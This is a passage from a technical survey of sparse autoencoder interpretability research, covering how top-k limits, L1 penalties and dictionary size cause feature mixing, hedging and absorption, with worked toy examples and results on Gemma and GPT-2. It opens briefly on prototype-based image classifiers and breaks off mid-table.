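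When ProtoPNet was changed so that only the best prototype of each class counted, its accuracy fell from 79.2% to 72.4% on birds but rose from 86.1% to 87.4% on cars. Adding up evidence from several parts seems to matter much more for birds than for cars.

One objection is that such an explanation is short because it leaves things out. If a bird had a woodpecker's head and another species' wings, the woodpecker score would stay at 6.5, and the explanation for that class would not show the conflict. FunnyBirds has 50 species but only 26 versions of the parts, so at least 24 species have no part unique to them. An explanation that points to one part cannot justify choosing any of these species over all the others.

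Peng, He and Chen reply that people usually recognise a category by one distinguishing feature, and that a longer list of prototypes makes it hard to see which one drove the decision. They add that users can still inspect all ten prototypes of a class to see which features the model uses in general. The explanation is also faithful to the last step of the computation, because a class's score depends almost entirely on its winning prototype.

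ProtoSolo measures how hard an explanation is to understand by counting its prototypes, not by testing people. Its counts also aren't directly comparable with ProtoPNet's, because the two methods define a prototype differently. In ProtoPNet, a prototype describes one location, while in ProtoSolo it is a 7-by-7 map of where a pattern appears across the whole image. A single ProtoSolo prototype can therefore draw on several parts of a bird at once, which may help accuracy but makes it harder to tell which part determined the classification.

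## What does a top-k limit do to features that occur together?

A top-k limit also applies during training, so it can change the dictionary vectors as well as which of them are on. A calculation with two features shows how.

### Two features, one latent at a time

Suppose a network has two features, f₁ and f₂, whose directions are perpendicular and have length 1. Each feature has a strength of 1 when present. Each occurs alone with probability r, both occur together with probability q, and the rest of the time neither occurs. An SAE has two latents, but only one can be on for any input. For simplicity, the SAE has no offsets and uses its dictionary vectors as encoder weights.

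The correct dictionary is f₁ and f₂. The alternative is to tilt each vector towards the other feature by an angle θ:

d₁ = cos θ · f₁ + sin θ · f₂

d₂ = sin θ · f₁ + cos θ · f₂

The squared error of a top-1 SAE is ‖x‖² − (x·d)², where d is the vector of the latent that is on. This gives two cases:

- If only f₁ is present, x·d₁ is cos θ, so the error is 1 − cos²θ = sin²θ. The same holds for f₂ and d₂.
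- If both are present, ‖x‖² is 2 and x·d₁ is cos θ + sin θ, whose square is 1 + sin 2θ. The error is 1 − sin 2θ.

The expected loss is therefore

L = 2r sin²θ + q(1 − sin 2θ)

Its derivative, 2r sin 2θ − 2q cos 2θ, is zero when tan 2θ = q/r. For r = 0.2 and q = 0.1, the best angle is about 13 degrees:

| Tilt | Error, one feature | Error, both features | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
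| 13° | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.076 |
| 45° | 0.50 | 0 | 0.200 |

The tilted dictionary is wrong but has a lower loss than the correct one. The mistake would be easy to miss, because each tilted vector still has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with its own feature.

Tilting only one vector gives a lower loss than tilting both equally. Only one latent is on when both features are present, so tilting the other latent's vector does not help. If d₂ stays at f₂ and only d₁ tilts, the best angle is 22.5 degrees and the loss falls to 0.059.

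For small angles (in radians), the tilt lowers the loss by about 2qθ on inputs with both features and raises it by about 2rθ² on inputs with one. Since θ² shrinks faster than θ, some tilt lowers the total loss however rarely the features occur together. If q = 0, the loss is lowest at θ = 0. A limit of one latent is therefore harmless exactly when the features exclude one another. Dorrell reaches a related result for L1 penalties, under which mutually exclusive categories are stable if their directions are at right angles.

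In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a version of this for any number of features and any k. If some inputs contain more than k features, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it even when it starts there. Setting k to the average number of features doesn't avoid the problem in an ordinary top-k SAE, because some inputs have more features than average.

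### What gets mixed in

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments mostly use BatchTopK SAEs, which apply the limit across a whole batch and so allow a fractional L0. Their smallest model has five features at right angles to one another in 20 dimensions. Each feature is on for 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. f₀ has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four features, which are uncorrelated with one another.

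An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained one with an L0 of 1.8, starting from the true dictionary so that a bad starting point couldn't explain the result. The latents for the other four features each picked up some of f₀ but nothing of one another. When the correlations were −0.4 instead, the same four latents picked up a negative component of f₀. Stronger correlations and lower L0s both increased the mixing, and below an L0 of 1.7 the latents barely resembled the true features.

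When the correlation was zero, there was no mixing. This is surprising, because uncorrelated features still occur together, which is enough to cause mixing according to the theorem. In the two-feature example, each feature is present on 30% of inputs, so if they were independent, they would occur together on 9% of inputs. That is just below the 10% that produced a tilt of 13 degrees.

The offset is a likely explanation, since the theorem leaves it out and the trained SAEs have one. An offset can supply the average amount of whatever the active latents miss. If f₀ is equally common whether or not f₁ is present, the latent for f₁ doesn't need to correct that average. If f₀ is rarer than usual when f₁ is present, the average is too high, and the latent for f₁ can correct it by subtracting some f₀. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat the negative mixing as a consequence of their theorem, but their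 proof uses only positive strengths, which can only produce positive mixing.

Negative mixing may be the more serious problem in language models, where most pairs of topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's example is a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of Harry Potter. Steering a model with such a latent would also push it away from Harry Potter. In the toy model, negative mixing appears even though the network's features are at right angles, because of correlations in the data combined with a top-k limit that is too low. A researcher who found the French poetry latent could mistake this effect for evidence that the network represents the two topics as opposites.

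### A wrong dictionary with a lower error

The larger model has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between them and a true L0 of 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 50 latents at three budgets:

| L0 of the SAE | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixes features, and those for common features are worst |
| 11 | All 50 features recovered |
| 18 | Some latents mix features, but many are correct |

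They then built an SAE from the true features and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, while that of the trained SAE with the mixed latents was 2.73, or 44% lower. The mixed latents therefore reduced the loss, so a better optimiser would not have helped.

This undermines a standard way of comparing SAEs. Researchers usually plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lower curve. In the 50-feature model, the true dictionary has higher error at every L0 below 11, so a researcher would reject a perfect SAE in favour of a wrong one. Bussmann and colleagues' finding that BatchTopK reconstructs better than top-k at the same L0 is therefore weak evidence that it finds better features. On Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SynthSAEBench, too, the type of SAE with the best reconstruction did not find the best features.

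A budget that is too high causes a different kind of damage. The post *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes the effect of changing the budget in an earlier toy model with 20 features and a true L0 of 5. At an L0 of 4, the shared feature f₀ lost its own latent and appeared in all the others. At 6, some latents were slightly wrong but showed no systematic mixing, and at 8 most were badly wrong. The post's explanation is that with latents to spare, many different dictionaries can reconstruct the data perfectly, and the loss does not favour the true one.

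This difference matters when the budget changes during training. In the 50-feature model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gradually moved the L0 to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps, then trained for another 5,000. The SAE still learned the right features when the L0 started at 20, but it ended with many wrong ones when the L0 started at 2. They suggest that a budget that is too low, unlike one that is too high, pushes the latents into a mixed arrangement that is a local minimum, which training can't easily leave once the budget grows. Longer training at the correct L0 might repair more of the damage, but the result is a good reason to start with a high L0 and lower it.

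The post also describes how to train without knowing the exact L0 by adding two reconstruction losses, one with a low budget and one with a high budget. With budgets of 4 and 8, some mixing remained when the losses had equal weight, but the SAE recovered all 20 features when the higher-budget loss had 20 times as much weight. The right weight could well be different for a real model, where there are no true features to check against.

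### Looking for the right budget

If many latents absorb some of the same feature, their dictionary vectors start to point in similar directions. In the two-feature example, the cosine similarity between d₁ and d₂ is 0 for the true dictionary and 0.45 after the 13-degree tilt. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso turn this into a test that needs no labels:

1. Train a series of SAEs with different values of L0.
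2. For each SAE, compute the cosine similarity between every pair of dictionary vectors, ignoring the sign.
3. Average these values and look for the L0 at which the average is lowest.

In the 50-feature model, the minimum was at the true L0 of 11. It stayed close to 11 with the features squeezed into 40 dimensions, where their directions had to overlap slightly. The test relies on the true features being nearly at right angles. If a network represents related concepts in similar directions, the directions in a correct dictionary would also be somewhat similar.

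They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google. In layer 5, the similarity was high at low L0, fell steeply until L0 reached about 200, and then stayed almost flat. The minimum was in the flat stretch, so the test was more useful for ruling out low L0 values than for picking a precise one. In layer 12, the similarity was lowest at an L0 of around 200.

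Gemma's true L0 is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso checked the test separately with *sparse probing*, which measures how well a simple classifier can predict labelled properties of a text from only a few latents. Across more than 100 probing tasks, performance peaked near the L0 at which the similarity stopped falling, and the same was true of Llama-3.2-1b. This supports the test but doesn't prove that 200 is the number of features in an average token, since a dictionary can be useful for probing and still be wrong in other ways.

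Most of the public SAEs checked have an L0 below 100. If the estimate of 200 to 250 for layer 12 is roughly right, many of the latents researchers have studied in Gemma are probably mixtures.

There may be no single correct L0 for a whole SAE. In layer 12, most projections of activations onto the dictionary vectors were closer to zero at an L0 of 750 than at 200, which suggests less mixing. But a large group of projections were unusually strong, which suggests more mixing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. A fixed k would fit even less well if some concepts need several latents each.

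### Too few latents

An SAE can also run short of latents altogether. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, study SAEs with fewer latents than there are features. They call the resulting mixture *feature hedging*, and their simplest case is an SAE with one latent and two features:

| How f₁ and f₂ occur | What the latent learns |
|---|---|
| Independently | f₁ only |
| f₂ only ever with f₁ | f₁ plus some f₂ |
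| Together more often than by chance | f₁ plus some f₂, unless the L1 penalty is high |
| Together less often than by chance | f₁ minus some f₂ |

In the independent case, the offset included f₂ at a strength of 0.2, equal to the fraction of the time f₂ occurred. This fits the idea that the offset prevents mixing between uncorrelated features.

The second row of the table is the easiest to check by hand. In that experiment, f₁ was alone on 20% of inputs and together with f₂ on 5%. Without the offset, the loss is 0.2 sin²θ + 0.05(1 − sin 2θ), which is lowest at about 13 degrees. The latent should then contain 0.24 times as much f₂ as f₁, and Chanin and colleagues measured about a quarter. A higher L1 penalty can't remove this mixture, because f₂ never occurs without f₁, so including f₂ in the latent doesn't make the latent fire more often.

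Hedging is easy to confuse with *feature absorption*, in which a general latent fails to fire where a more specific one does. Widening an SAE reduces hedging, which comes from the reconstruction error, but worsens absorption, which comes from the pressure towards sparsity.

To look for hedging in real language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. They also trained the original SAE for just as long without the extra latents. If the old latents had contained parts of features that now had their own latents, the further training should remove those parts. They therefore measured how far the old dictionary vectors shifted along the directions of the new ones and subtracted the shift along random directions.

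A single latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents responded to HTML links to CSS files, which set the style of a web page. The old latent that changed most was the one for "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use. The toy model predicts this kind of overlap between a general and a specific feature.

Among Gemma-2-2b SAEs with widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was much stronger at 4,096 latents and below, but all of them showed some. Changing L0 between about 5 and 200 made little difference by comparison, although hedging was somewhat stronger in BatchTopK SAEs with a very low L0.

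That seems to contradict *Sparse but Wrong* on the importance of L0, but the measure detects only mixing with features that gain a latent when the SAE grows. In the five-feature model, every feature already had a latent and the low budget still mixed them, so such mixing could go undetected. The L0 values also stopped at 200, roughly where the later work puts the right value.

The best L0 also depends on the number of latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for the 50-feature model, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features an input contains on average. Even at that L0, the latents contained some of the features that had no latent of their own. A correct L0 therefore removes only the mixing caused by the top-k limit.

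### How often can features occur together?

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the data determine the feature directions if features occur together rarely enough. It measures this by the fraction of inputs containing one feature that also contain another. The proof requires the largest such fraction, over all pairs of features, to be well below 1/√n, where n is the number of features. It also requires each input to contain only a few features, each feature to be reasonably strong when present, and the directions to be nearly at right angles.

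They also prove that a simplified version of their training method finds all the features under these and some further conditions. The method sets each latent's offset so that the latent fires at a chosen rate, rather than using a top-k rule. In the proof, the latents learn without influencing one another.

In a simulation with 256 features, the threshold is 1/16, or about 6%. The share of features recovered fell sharply as the largest fraction approached this value. The threshold gets stricter as the number of features grows:

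| Number of features | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 256 | 6.3% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

Real text constantly violates this condition. Nearly every mention of Djokovic is also about tennis, so the fraction for that pair alone is close to 100%. The theorem therefore gives little reason for confidence about language models.

However, recovery is still possible above the threshold for some methods. In the five-feature model with positive correlations, more than half of the inputs with f₁ also contained f₀, which is above the threshold of 1/√5, or about 45%. The SAE with the right L0 still found every feature. That was a tiny model with directions at exact right angles, so it doesn't show how far real SAEs can exceed the threshold.

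*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) needs a much weaker condition for its result on top-k SAEs, which is that two training runs produce nearly the same dictionary and codes. Features may occur together often, as long as the combinations vary enough and no two features always appear together. The SAE must also reconstruct well, and the dictionary vectors that occur together must be distinct enough. This result doesn't show that the dictionary is right, because every run could learn the same mixture of features if a low k favours it.

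### Is top-k to blame?

These faults also appear in SAEs without a top-k rule. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU SAEs, which have no fixed k, on the 50-feature model, the similarity between dictionary vectors was again lowest at an L0 of 11 and rose on either side. In layer 12 of Gemma, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs with a low L0 both had poor probing results, and the dictionary vectors within each were similar to one another. The one-latent SAE that hedged had no top-k rule either. The main cause is therefore having too few latents, or too few active at once, whether or not a top-k rule sets the limit.

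An SAE's design affects how easily researchers end up with the wrong L0. With JumpReLU, a wide range of penalties in the toy model led to an L0 close to 11, whereas a top-k SAE uses whatever k the researcher sets. JumpReLU SAEs also did much better than BatchTopK SAEs at probing when L0 was high, perhaps because each latent could keep a suitable threshold. The hedging experiment showed that a strong L1 penalty can prevent some positive mixing, which may be why BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than L1 SAEs on Gemma.

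### A tiny budget on purpose

A small k and a small dictionary can still be useful for sorting activations into a few broad categories. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used them to classify the steps in a language model's written reasoning. They averaged the activations over each sentence and trained top-k SAEs with k = 3 and between 5 and 50 latents, compared with the thousands or millions in ordinary SAEs.

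Venhoff and colleagues set the number of latents to the number of kinds of reasoning step they expect, and they choose k on the assumption that a sentence involves one to three of those kinds. With so few latents, the SAE has to capture the largest differences between sentences and can't use latents for details of wording. The researchers describe this as a form of clustering.

A language model named each category from example sentences, with labels such as "Applying Known Formulas". Other language models scored how consistent, complete and distinct the categories were. The scores levelled off at around 10 to 20 categories. For a model with 15 categories, a person wrote their own labels without seeing the language model's, and 14 of the 15 matched at least partly.

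Venhoff and colleagues also used the categories for steering. They trained one steering vector per category for a base model, the version of the network before reasoning training, and added a vector whenever the base and reasoning models disagreed about the next token. They chose the vector for the latent that was strongest in the reasoning model. For two models trained by reinforcement learning, this closed about 77% of the gap between base and reasoning models in accuracy on maths problems. Choosing the category at random closed only 20 to 28%, so the SAE's choice of category mattered. Because this procedure uses only the strongest latent, it treats the categories as exclusive even though the SAE allows three at once.

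The latents can be useful without being separate features of the network, and one result suggests that they aren't separate. The cosine similarities between dictionary vectors were consistently close to 1. By Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's test, this is a sign of extreme mixing, although the similarities may also be high because averaging over sentences leaves a large component that all the activations share. Venhoff and colleagues found the similarities unhelpful for comparing taxonomies, so they had a language model judge how distinct the category descriptions were.

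The similarities also make the evidence that the categories are stable harder to interpret. Venhoff and colleagues retrained a 15-latent SAE with five random seeds and matched the latents between runs. On average, 93.3% of the pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.7, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large SAEs. But if the vectors within each run are very similar to one another, even latents for different categories can easily exceed 0.7.

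A small top-k limit may also hide differences between reasoning steps. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) models a reasoning activation as a fixed amount of one direction plus random variation spread over many others. If variation with a total size of 1 is spread evenly over 100 directions, each direction typically contributes about 0.1. A code with three active latents would then keep the fixed part and lose most of the variation, so steps that differ in many small ways could end up in the same category.

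## Do sparse autoencoders without a hard limit still push features apart?

An L1 SAE has no limit on how many latents can be active at once. But its penalty is lower when one latent represents what would otherwise take two, so training still favors latents that don't fire together.

### A dog and a labrador

Suppose a network represents "dog" and "labrador" as perpendicular directions of length 1. A dog of another breed gives the activation (1, 0). A labrador gives (1, 1), because every labrador is a dog. The correct dictionary has one latent for each direction, and both are on for a labrador.

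The SAE can instead replace the labrador vector with one that points halfway between the two features, (0.71, 0.71). With a value of 1.41, this merged vector rebuilds (1, 1), so the dog latent can stay off.

| Input | Correct code | Penalised total | Merged code | Penalised total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog of another breed | dog = 1 | 1 | dog = 1 | 1 |
| Labrador | dog = 1, labrador = 1 | 2 | merged = 1.41 | 1.41 |

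Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so the penalty, however small, determines which one has the lower loss. If 20% of inputs are about other dogs and 5% are about labradors, merging lowers the average total activation from 0.30 to 0.27.

A simple encoder can produce the merged code. It computes the dog latent as the first entry of the activation minus the second, which gives 0 for labradors and 1 for other dogs. The dog latent's dictionary vector has a cosine similarity of 1 to the true direction, but the latent doesn't fire on labradors, which are a fifth of all dogs, so its recall is 0.8. The merged latent fires on all labradors and nothing else, but its dictionary vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to the labrador direction.

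The features don't have to be perpendicular, because two vectors of length 1 always add up to a vector shorter than 2 unless they point the same way. If the strengths vary, the general latent may weaken without dropping to zero. For the activation (2, 1), the code with the smaller sum sets the dog latent to 1 instead of 2 and the merged latent to 1.41, for a total of 2.41 instead of 3.

The merger does not increase reconstruction error because "labrador" never occurs without "dog". If the activation (0, 1) were common, the SAE would still need a pure labrador vector.

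### Features that always come in pairs

Now suppose every image has one colour and one shape, both at full strength. If red and blue point in opposite directions along a horizontal axis, and circle and square along a vertical one, the activations lie at the four corners of a square. The sparsity penalty per image is 2 with four latents along the axes, but 1.41 with four along the diagonals. SAEs trained on toy data of this kind mostly learn the diagonals, each of which represents a pair such as "red circle".

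This isn't clearly a mistake. A network with four exclusive features along the diagonals would produce the same four points, so the data gives no reason to prefer the original axes.

If the strengths of the colour and the shape instead vary independently between 0 and 1, the activations fill the whole square. For strengths a and b, the penalty on the axis latents is a + b, which averages 1. The penalty on the diagonal latents is 1.41 times the larger of a and b, which averages 0.94. The penalty is still lower for the diagonals, and SAEs learn them even more consistently. But this time the data do contain evidence for the axes, because the horizontal and vertical coordinates are independent and the diagonal ones are not. A method that looked for independent components could find the axes, so the preference for pairs comes from the penalty.

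Inputs with a single feature favor latents along the true feature directions, because diagonal latents make the sparsity penalty for a lone feature 1.41 times as large. With perfect reconstruction, the true directions have the lower average penalty once such inputs make up about 22% of the data. Yet even at 75%, trained SAEs only sometimes find the true directions, which suggests that training doesn't always reach the dictionary with the lowest penalty.

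### First letters

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained an L1 SAE on four features in 50 dimensions, using the same frequencies as the dog example. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only with another, more general one, the general feature's latent stopped firing on inputs that contained both, and the specific latent's dictionary vector became a blend of the two features. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and prove that it lowers the loss. The latents for the two unrelated features stayed correct.

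To look for absorption in real models, they needed a general property whose presence anyone can check, and chose the first letter of a word:

1. They gave Gemma 2 2B examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at that word.
2. They trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words.
3. For each letter, they found the SAE latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.
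4. They compared the latent with the probe on the remaining words.

No SAE did as well as the probes. In one SAE, the main latent for "starts with S" had an F1 of 0.81 but did not fire on "short", a word the model can spell. A latent for the word "short" fired instead. The "short" latent's dictionary vector had a cosine similarity of 0.12 to the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly as the main latent usually does, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction.

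Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model uses the part of the "short" latent's vector that lies along the probe direction. Switching off the latent strongly reduced the model's preference for S over other letters, but had no significant effect when they first removed the probe direction from the latent's vector.

They then counted such cases automatically. A case qualified if the probe recognised the letter, all the main latents for that letter were inactive, and one other latent pointing slightly in the probe's direction had by far the largest effect on the answer. Absorption appeared in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma and a few they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The count is probably too low because it leaves out cases where the main latents fire weakly or several latents absorb the letter together.

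First letters are close to a worst case for absorption, since a token always has the same first letter. The test doesn't measure how much absorption affects looser hierarchies, such as tennis and the names of tennis players.

One SAE had separate latents for uppercase and lowercase L, much like the separate latents for base64 letters and digits. This *feature splitting* is less of a problem for researchers than absorption, because they can find both latents and combine them. With absorption, a latent fails to activate on individual words, which is hard to notice without a list of all the words that should activate it.

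Absorption requires an encoder that differs from the dictionary. A *tied* SAE uses its dictionary vectors as encoder weights, so a dog latent with the vector (1, 0) scores a labrador the same as any other dog and can't activate for one and not the other. Tied SAEs recover nested features in small toy data, even when they have more latents than features. With fewer latents than features, they mix features again. Tied SAEs for Gemma 2 2B still show patterns that look like absorption, perhaps because the model has more features than the SAE has latents.

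### When two latents can coexist

Dorrell explains splitting and absorption with a condition that every optimal L1 dictionary must meet. For two latents, A and B, it works as follows:

1. Divide B's value on each input by B's average over all inputs.
2. Keep only the inputs on which A is off.
3. Find the smallest and largest of the remaining values.

The condition is then

smallest ≤ 1 − cos θ ≤ largest

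where θ is the angle between the two dictionary vectors. It must also hold with A and B swapped. With more than two latents, each input in step 2 becomes a point with one coordinate per latent, and the list of values of 1 − cos θ must lie in the *convex hull* of these points, the smallest region that contains them and every straight line between them.

The table applies the condition to three pairs of on-off latents.

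| A and B | B's range when A is off | 1 − cos θ | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent features, each on 30% of inputs | 0 to 3.3 | 1 | Yes |
| "Dog" and "labrador" | 0 to 0 | 1 | No |
| "Dog of another breed" and merged labrador | 0 to 20 | 0.29 | Yes |

Independent features pass because each still takes its full range of values while the other is off, and correlated features can pass for the same reason. Nested features fail because "labrador" is always zero when "dog" is off, so the two could coexist only if their vectors were identical.

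A small change to the correct dictionary shows why it's unstable. Lower the dog latent on labradors from 1 to 1 − ε, and tilt the labrador vector from (0, 1) towards (ε, 1) to make up the difference. The total for a labrador becomes

1 − ε + √(1 + ε²)

which is about 2 − ε when ε is small. The total keeps falling until ε reaches 1 and the dog latent is off, so there is no stable point along the way. If labradors sometimes appeared without "dog", the tilted vector would leave an error on those inputs.

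Splitting and absorption both turn features that overlap in the data, such as "dog" and the breeds nested within it, into latents that exclude one another. Splitting replaces "dog" with a latent for each breed, and only one of these is on at a time. Absorption keeps a latent that looks like "dog" but fires only on dogs whose breed has no latent of its own. In Dorrell's account, absorption is therefore splitting with an extra latent for the remaining dogs.

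A related condition applies when the dictionary leaves out a feature. If "labrador" has no latent and occurs only with "dog", an optimal dictionary has to mix some of the labrador direction into the dog vector, as in the hedging experiments with a single latent.

The latents in an optimal code also compete directly. With dictionary vectors of length 1, a penalty of 2λ per unit and no offset, the best value of latent i is

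zᵢ = x·dᵢ − λ − Σ (dᵢ·dⱼ) zⱼ, or 0 if this is negative

where the sum runs over all the other latents. Each active latent inhibits those whose vectors point in similar directions. On a labrador, the merged latent has a value of 1.41 − λ and a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the dog vector, so it lowers the dog latent by about 1 − 0.71λ. This leaves −0.29λ, and the dog latent switches off. Unlike softmax, the rule involves no competition between latents at right angles. A standard encoder can only imitate this inhibition through its weights and offsets.

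### One latent for every ray

If an SAE has spare latents, the sparsity penalty also favors merging features that aren't nested. Whenever two latents with different vectors are active on an input, a new latent pointing in the direction of their sum could reconstruct the same activation with a lower penalty. Dorrell credits Demian Till with an earlier version of this argument, that an SAE with enough latents should represent combinations of features instead of the features themselves.

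For the three colours and three shapes, the overlapping code with six latents has an L1 penalty of 2 per image. A one-hot code with nine latents, one for each colour-shape pair, has a penalty of 1.41. With enough latents, an L1 penalty therefore favours the one-hot code, even though the penalty allows any overlap.

In the limit, each input activates at most one latent. Inputs can share a latent only if they lie on the same ray, a half-line starting at the decoder's offset. If red and circle can vary separately in strength, each ratio of their strengths has its own ray, so splitting continues as long as there are latents to add. Inputs very close to the offset need no latent, because activating one would increase the training loss.

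Dorrell illustrates this with cross-shaped data. The SAE had 30 latents but used only four, one for each arm. Real SAEs are far from this limit, since they have far fewer latents than there are distinct activations. The argument still shows which way widening pushes an SAE, and this is consistent with the higher absorption rates in wider SAEs.

### Two latents for one variable

A sparse autoencoder can also split a two-directional variable, such as sentiment from negative to positive, into two latents that never fire together. A latent's activation can't be negative, so a single latent can represent the whole range only if the decoder's offset is at one end of it.

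With perfect reconstruction, the average penalty is proportional to the average distance from the offset. Take a variable with the values −1, 0 and 1:

| Share of inputs at −1, 0 and 1 | One latent, offset at −1 | Two latents, offset at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The best offset is the median. If more than half of the inputs share the lowest value, the median equals that value and one latent is enough. Otherwise, the median usually lies inside the range, and the SAE needs two latents with opposite vectors. Dorrell proves that two are always enough for a variable of this kind, even if some of its values form a separate cluster.

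This matches a pattern that Sun and colleagues (2025) found in SAEs for Gemma 2. Latents that fired on 10 to 50% of tokens came in opposite pairs, and the pairs disappeared when the SAE allowed negative values. A researcher who saw only the firing patterns might conclude that the network has two exclusive features, when it may have a single direction that the SAE split into two latents.

Opposite latents can also hide real overlap. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example in which a network stores two features in opposite directions. If both are present, with strengths of 1.0 and 0.8, they mostly cancel, leaving only 0.2 of the first in the activation. The SAE then detects the first feature weakly and misses the second. In this case, the network loses the information before the SAE receives the activation.

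### Nested latents in GPT-2

Dorrell tested the condition on a public L1 SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, using about 65,000 tokens of the kind of web text the SAE was trained on. About 3,700 latents fired on more than 0.5% of the tokens. None of the 14 million ordered pairs of these latents violated the condition. Including rarer latents raised the number of pairs to 77 million, and there were still no violations.

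However, the test is easy to pass. When a latent fires on 0.5% of tokens, its typical value when firing is 200 times its average over all tokens, while 1 − cos θ is at most 2. A single firing at a hundredth of that typical value, on a token where the other latent is off, is enough to meet the upper limit. The result therefore rules out strict nesting between common latents, but it is weak evidence that the SAE is close to optimal.

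Pairs did fail when Dorrell applied the same SAE to activations it was not trained on:

| Activations from GPT-2 Small | Violating pairs |
|---|---|
| Layer 8, the training layer | 0 |
| Layers 7 and 9 | 0 |
| Layer 6 | 22 |
| Layer 4 | 146 |
| Layer 10 | 3 |

Violations also occurred at layer 8 on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, but not on English Wikipedia. On English web text, one latent responds to foreign words such as "résumé". On French text, it fires so widely that some grammar latents fire only when it does. In the training data, these grammar latents almost always fire without it (2,115 times out of 2,129 in one case). Whether two latents are nested therefore depends on the text as well as on the SAE.

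In an optimal code, the reconstruction error along an active latent's vector equals λ. For this SAE, λ was about 2.32, and the median error across latents was 2.38. But ordinary training also pushes the average error towards λ, because the gradient for a latent's encoder offset is zero there. The agreement therefore suggests that training had settled, which could also happen at a dictionary that isn't optimal.

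### A yellow shovel

If latents simply represented separate properties, adding a property to a description should activate more latents and leave the old ones active. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* by adding up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns. They compared the latents active on the noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel".

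Typically, 20 to 60% of the noun's original latents switched off. This share grew with the number of adjectives and often with layer depth. A top-k SAE can't keep all its old latents active if it has to add new ones, but most of the SAEs in this test had no fixed limit on active latents per token.

Absorption could explain part of the loss if, for example, a latent for yellow tools replaced a more general one. Bolik and colleagues doubt that it's the main cause, because the losses followed similar trends across types of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption. This argument is limited because Matryoshka SAEs may still have some absorption.

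In the smallest Gemma 3 model, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active in an earlier layer scored near zero on the noun before the encoder applied its cutoff, and few scored clearly negative. This doesn't rule out absorption, because in the dog example the encoder's score for "dog" on a labrador is exactly zero.

The network itself may also represent "shovel" differently after "yellow", since it can combine the two words in ways other than adding a yellow part to a shovel part. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active in earlier layers, so the model may have already used them and stopped representing them. The experiment shows that latents on real text don't combine like a list of properties, but it doesn't show how much of this comes from the SAE and how much from the network.

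### Two hundred fits without a merger

The theory describes the best possible dictionary, but training may produce a different one. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested this with 256 features in 64 dimensions. Each feature was on for one input in 32, with a strength between 1 and 2. In some runs, a chosen share of the features came in nested pairs, like "dog" and "labrador". Without nesting, about eight features were on at a time.

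Plascencia trained 200 L1 SAEs, with 20 random starts for each of ten combinations of nesting, penalty and dictionary size. A run counted as a full recovery if every true feature matched its own dictionary vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. It counted as a merger if some vector almost exactly matched a blend of two features.

The SAEs produced no full recoveries and no mergers, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair. They reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but only 0.42% of the true features had a matching vector. The share of latents that were on was 10 to 28 times the true share of active features. At the strongest penalty, about 120 of the 256 latents were on for an average input. Plascencia calls this a *diffuse* solution.

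For the settings with the best median alignment, doubling the number of updates raised the median of the features' best cosine similarities only from 0.727 to 0.729. Plascencia then trained 3,300 more SAEs with the usual small batches, across 165 combinations of settings, and again found no recoveries or mergers. A third of these SAEs had only 128 latents, so they couldn't have recovered all 256 features. In one comparison, using 512 latents instead of 256 raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%.

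This doesn't necessarily contradict Dorrell's theory that nested features should merge or split. The theory's conditions apply to codes that are optimal for each input, while an SAE has to compute its code in a single pass. Plascencia also points out that the results don't show that training missed the minimum of its objective.

A rough calculation for the data without nesting suggests that a diffuse code may even be close to that minimum. Random directions in 64 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.125. If the encoder measures each feature by projecting the activation onto its direction, the other active features add noise of about 0.5, which is large compared with strengths of 1 to 2. Three codes then compare as follows at the largest penalty in the experiment, 0.01 per unit, with the loss counting half the squared error:

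| Code | Half the squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True features, exact values | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| True features, values from projections | about 1 | about 0.12 | about 1.1 |
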